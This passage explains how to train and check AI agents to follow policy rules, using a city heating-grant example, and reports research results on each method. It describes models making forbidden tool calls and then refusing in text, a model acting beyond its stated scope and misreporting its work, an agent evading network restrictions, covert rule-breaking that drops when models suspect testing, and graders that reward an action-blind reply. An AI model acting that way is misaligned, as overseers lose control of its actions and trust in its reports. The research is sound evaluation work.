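4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with the specification scores new answers. It doesn't see the chain of thought, because rewarding that text could teach the model to write misleading reasoning.

The heating agent could learn Rule 4.2 this way, but if the council raised the ceiling to 2,500 euros, the agent might still recall 2,400. The method suits duties that rarely change, such as "apply the version of the rule in the file" or "refer the case if the rule doesn't settle it". The figures are better left in the documents the agent retrieves.

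Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the original 2022 method, a model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and reinforcement learning used these judgements in place of human judgements about harmful content. The constitution published in January 2026 is much longer than that list. In it, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and favours judgement over fixed rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses the document to generate training conversations and rank answers.

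An agent that has learned why the ceiling exists might deal sensibly with the freelancer. But the same flexibility is a drawback with the family on 2,410 euros, because the city needs to give every such family the same answer, however sympathetic the case.

### Rewarding features and practising the work

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI took a more piecemeal approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke the desired behaviour into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the reward is

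reward = helpfulness score + Σ *wᵢ* × *φᵢ*,

where *φᵢ* is the estimate for statement *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to examples that they had already ranked from ideal to unacceptable. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

For the heating letter, the statements might be "names the rule behind the decision", "tells the applicant how to appeal" and "promises something that the file doesn't support". To change a rule, developers edit a statement and retrain, without collecting thousands of new human judgements. But the grader evaluates only text, so the agent can earn the full reward for a good letter even if it enters the wrong decision in the database.

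Developers can reward an agent's actions as well, by having it practice in a simulated workplace. They give the agent a written policy, a set of tools and a database of invented customers. A second model plays a customer with a scripted goal. The agent talks to this customer and uses its tools, and a program checks the result. The simulated shop in τ-bench has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database (*CAST*, 2026). A run there succeeds if the final database matches the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required words (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). Developers can run the same task several times and use the result of this check as a reward to reinforce the successful runs.

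### Enforcing a rule outside the model

The city could also leave the model unchanged and put ordinary software between the agent and the database. The software would reject any grant for an income of 2,610 euros, whatever the agent argued. It could also reject a refusal that cites Rule 4.2 for an income of 2,310 euros. That would expose an agent that follows the old note, although the agent might then refuse on some other ground. If the council changed the ceiling, a programmer would need to edit only one number.

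This works only if the software receives the right income. If the agent wrongly counts a one-off bonus, the software will apply the ceiling to the wrong figure. Somebody must also decide which of the freelancer's months count before the software can apply the ceiling.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, provide the best evidence for such a layer. They gave six models simulated jobs in fields such as finance, law and employment, with tools that could reach sensitive data. Some requests were legitimate, but most were attempts to manipulate the model into a forbidden action. They ran every request with neutral instructions, with added safety instructions, and with encouragement to use the tools, producing 17,420 usable runs. A program checked each tool call against fixed rules and separately checked whether the model's final message was a refusal.

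All six models sometimes refused in words after making a forbidden tool call. Even with the safety instructions, this happened in 219 manipulative runs (about 5%). When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, and 211 of those (79%) contained a forbidden call. The heating agent would do the same if it opened a neighbour's file and then told the caller that it couldn't disclose the neighbour's income.

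Some of these cases are less serious than they sound, because the model may have looked something up, realised that it shouldn't share it, and then declined in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the lookup is already the violation, which is right when the file belongs to a neighbour. The scores also partly reflect how often a model uses tools. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

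They hypothesize that this happens because safety training mostly shapes text, while a partly separate process inside the model selects tool calls. Their results fit this only partly. Adding a few sentences of safety instructions raised GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 31% to 73%, and the other five models also improved, so written instructions do affect tool calls.

When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results, leaks into the models' messages fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, and the researchers conclude that enforcement did not detectably deter them. But the design made a deterrent effect almost impossible to find, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software denied a call, and by then the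 run already counted as containing an attempt. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest using the same software rules as a reward in training, which might reduce the attempts, but they haven't tried it.

The methods have different uses, and the city would probably combine them.

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a written specification | General duties that rarely change, such as referring unclear cases | The model may recall an outdated rule |
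| Rule-based rewards | Features that a grader can recognise in a text | The text can be right and the action wrong |
| Practice in a simulated workplace | Procedures with several steps and tools | It needs tasks with a known outcome |
| Software outside the model | Exact limits and access rights | It can't interpret, and it relies on the data it receives |

### What the grader has to see

A reward can teach the agent to follow a procedure only if the grader can tell when the agent skipped a step. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated refund desk. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility, pay or escalate, and reply, in that order. A script produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run, such as paying the refund without checking eligibility. The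 customer still got the right outcome in 175 of the faulty runs, and the final reply was unchanged in 200.

| Grader | Faulty runs flagged (of 300) | Correct runs flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the final outcome only | 125 | 0 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees the request and the reply | 184 | 33 |
| Same model, sees every step and checks each one | 257 | 0 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees every step and checks each one | 297 | 100 |
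| Program with eight fixed rules | 200 | 0 |

The first row follows from how Mohammadi defined the faults. The second looks respectable until one compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

In the fault categories that left the reply unchanged, the judge that saw only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults, depending on the category. It flagged the correct runs just as often because their replies were identical, so its discrimination was zero. The small model in the fourth row flagged nearly everything. If either supplied the reward, the agent would lose no reward by skipping the eligibility check.

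The judge that checked every step found all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but it missed most of the faults in the reply itself. Mohammadi had added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply in 50 runs, using four wordings. The judge caught one wording all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs. The eight-rule program missed all 50 because it doesn't read the reply. It also missed the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. A stricter rule about the order of steps caught all 50 of those repeated lookups, but when a real model ran the desk, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original eight rules had passed. Some of those agents may have found another acceptable order of steps. A developer who used the stricter rule as a reward would train agents to follow one fixed sequence.

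These faults were artificial and came from a single simulated desk, and the share that a grader misses depends on which ones Mohammadi chose to insert. When the real model made its own mistakes, the eight rules and the outcome check flagged 13 of 60 runs. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which usually shows in the reply.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for hidden violations in successful runs. They ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 read the full transcripts to check whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements about the policy and the data were true, and whether it had done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and task area, failed at least one check. That range overstates how often agents broke the rules, because the checks also counted ignoring a customer's preference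 or leaving a question unanswered as failures. GPT-5 was also one of the three models tested, so it graded its own runs as well as the other models'.

### How well agents follow policies

The older versions of τ-bench are no longer much use for measuring the strongest models. On the telecom tasks of its successor τ²-bench, the top score is 99.3% according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which compiles developers' self-reported results. Even after revision, τ-bench also contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a fixed correct answer, according to *J-tau* (2026). *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits in which small ambiguities in a policy changed whether a run counted as a success. Rule 4.2 would have caused the same problem if a developer had used the freelancer as a test case without noticing the gap in the rule.

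*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor. The agent works for an invented bank whose products and procedures fill 698 documents. It has to search them for the relevant rules and for the names of some of its tools. The 97 tasks require an average of about 19 documents and 10 tool calls each, and a run succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked that each task had a correct solution.

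The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed just 39.7% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open. Many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order she made them. Others believed a customer who said the bank had approved her disputes, when the system still listed one as under review.

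Newer models do much better, though even the best fails almost half the time. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same tasks, Qwen3.8 Max came first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones because the set-up may differ.

All of these tests use a simulated customer. Annotators read 194 of the banking conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have ruined the task. This low error rate doesn't establish that simulated customers behave like real ones, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

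### Getting it right every time

If an agent has a 90% chance of handling each application correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. The similarly named pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of the attempts succeeds. On the shop tasks that Cao and colleagues ran, GPT-5 had a pass@4 of 92%, an average success rate of 79% and a pass^4 of 58%. A city that decides each application once would find pass@4 the least relevant of the three.

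Errors on repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the right bank documents, it succeeded 39.7% of the time. If its attempts were independent, four in a row would all succeed 2.5% of the time, but they did so 26.8% of the time. The model completes some tasks reliably and almost always fails others.

The city should find out which pattern its agent follows. If the errors are random, it can run each application three times and take the majority decision, which would raise a success rate of 90% to 97.2%. If the agent decides every freelancer's application wrongly, the majority decision will also be wrong, and freelancers will lose out each time. Failures seem to be concentrated in certain kinds of request, including unclear ones. On the leaderboard of CAR-bench, another benchmark of agents with tools, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded three times in a row on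 80% of the basic tasks but only 46% of those in which it had to resolve an ambiguity.

### Does the agent comply because of the rule?

An agent can make the correct decision and quote Rule 4.2 correctly while ignoring the rule. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a model breaking limits it had stated itself. In simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have realised that the exercises were simulated.

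The second of those caveats applies to most research on rule-following, including the most thorough test of deliberative alignment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained the models o3 and o4-mini on a short specification against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those used in training. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. The researchers designed the situations to provoke covert actions, so these rates don't measure how often the models take them in everyday use.

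The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising tests rather than following the specification. The thirtyfold fall is probably too large for test recognition alone to explain, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain in ordinary use.

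The city can test the influence of Rule 4.2 more directly by changing the rule but not the applicant's file. If the ceiling rises to 2,700 euros, an income of 2,610 euros qualifies. The table compares an agent that applies the rule in the file with one that learned the figure 2,400 in training and one that follows the old note.

| Ceiling in the rule | Income | Old note | Applies the rule | Learned "2,400" | Follows the note |
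|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2,610 | yes | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 2,700 | 2,610 | yes | grants | refuses | refuses |
| 2,700 | 2,610 | no | grants | refuses | grants |
| 2,200 | 2,310 | no | refuses | grants | grants |

The second row shows which agent applies the rule, and the third distinguishes the other two agents. If an agent quotes the new ceiling of 2,700 euros in its letter but still refuses someone with an income of 2,610 euros, it isn't deciding the case by the rule it quotes.

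As in other replays, the city would have to change the figure everywhere, including in guidance notes and letter templates, and run each version several times. The new figure should be believable, since an odd one could reveal the test. Changing the figure tests only whether the agent uses the threshold. To test whether it reads the rest of the rule, the city could add a sentence that excludes one-off bonuses and see whether the decision changes for an applicant who received one.

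### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October as part of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, partly because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The details come from a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. The press coverage gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short. Mint adds that the incident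 of 20 September, in which an agent in training got around network restrictions, involved a different model.

The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Journal it is hard to balance this persistence against staying in scope. A checker that looks only at results could produce this conflict. Suppose the heating agent can't find an applicant's income and queries a tax database it has no permission to use. It then makes the correct decision and receives the full reward, while an agent that stops and asks a caseworker receives nothing unless the developers have also rewarded referrals. It is unknown whether something like this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and continue to refine the underlying model, and reports up to early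 October give no new release date.
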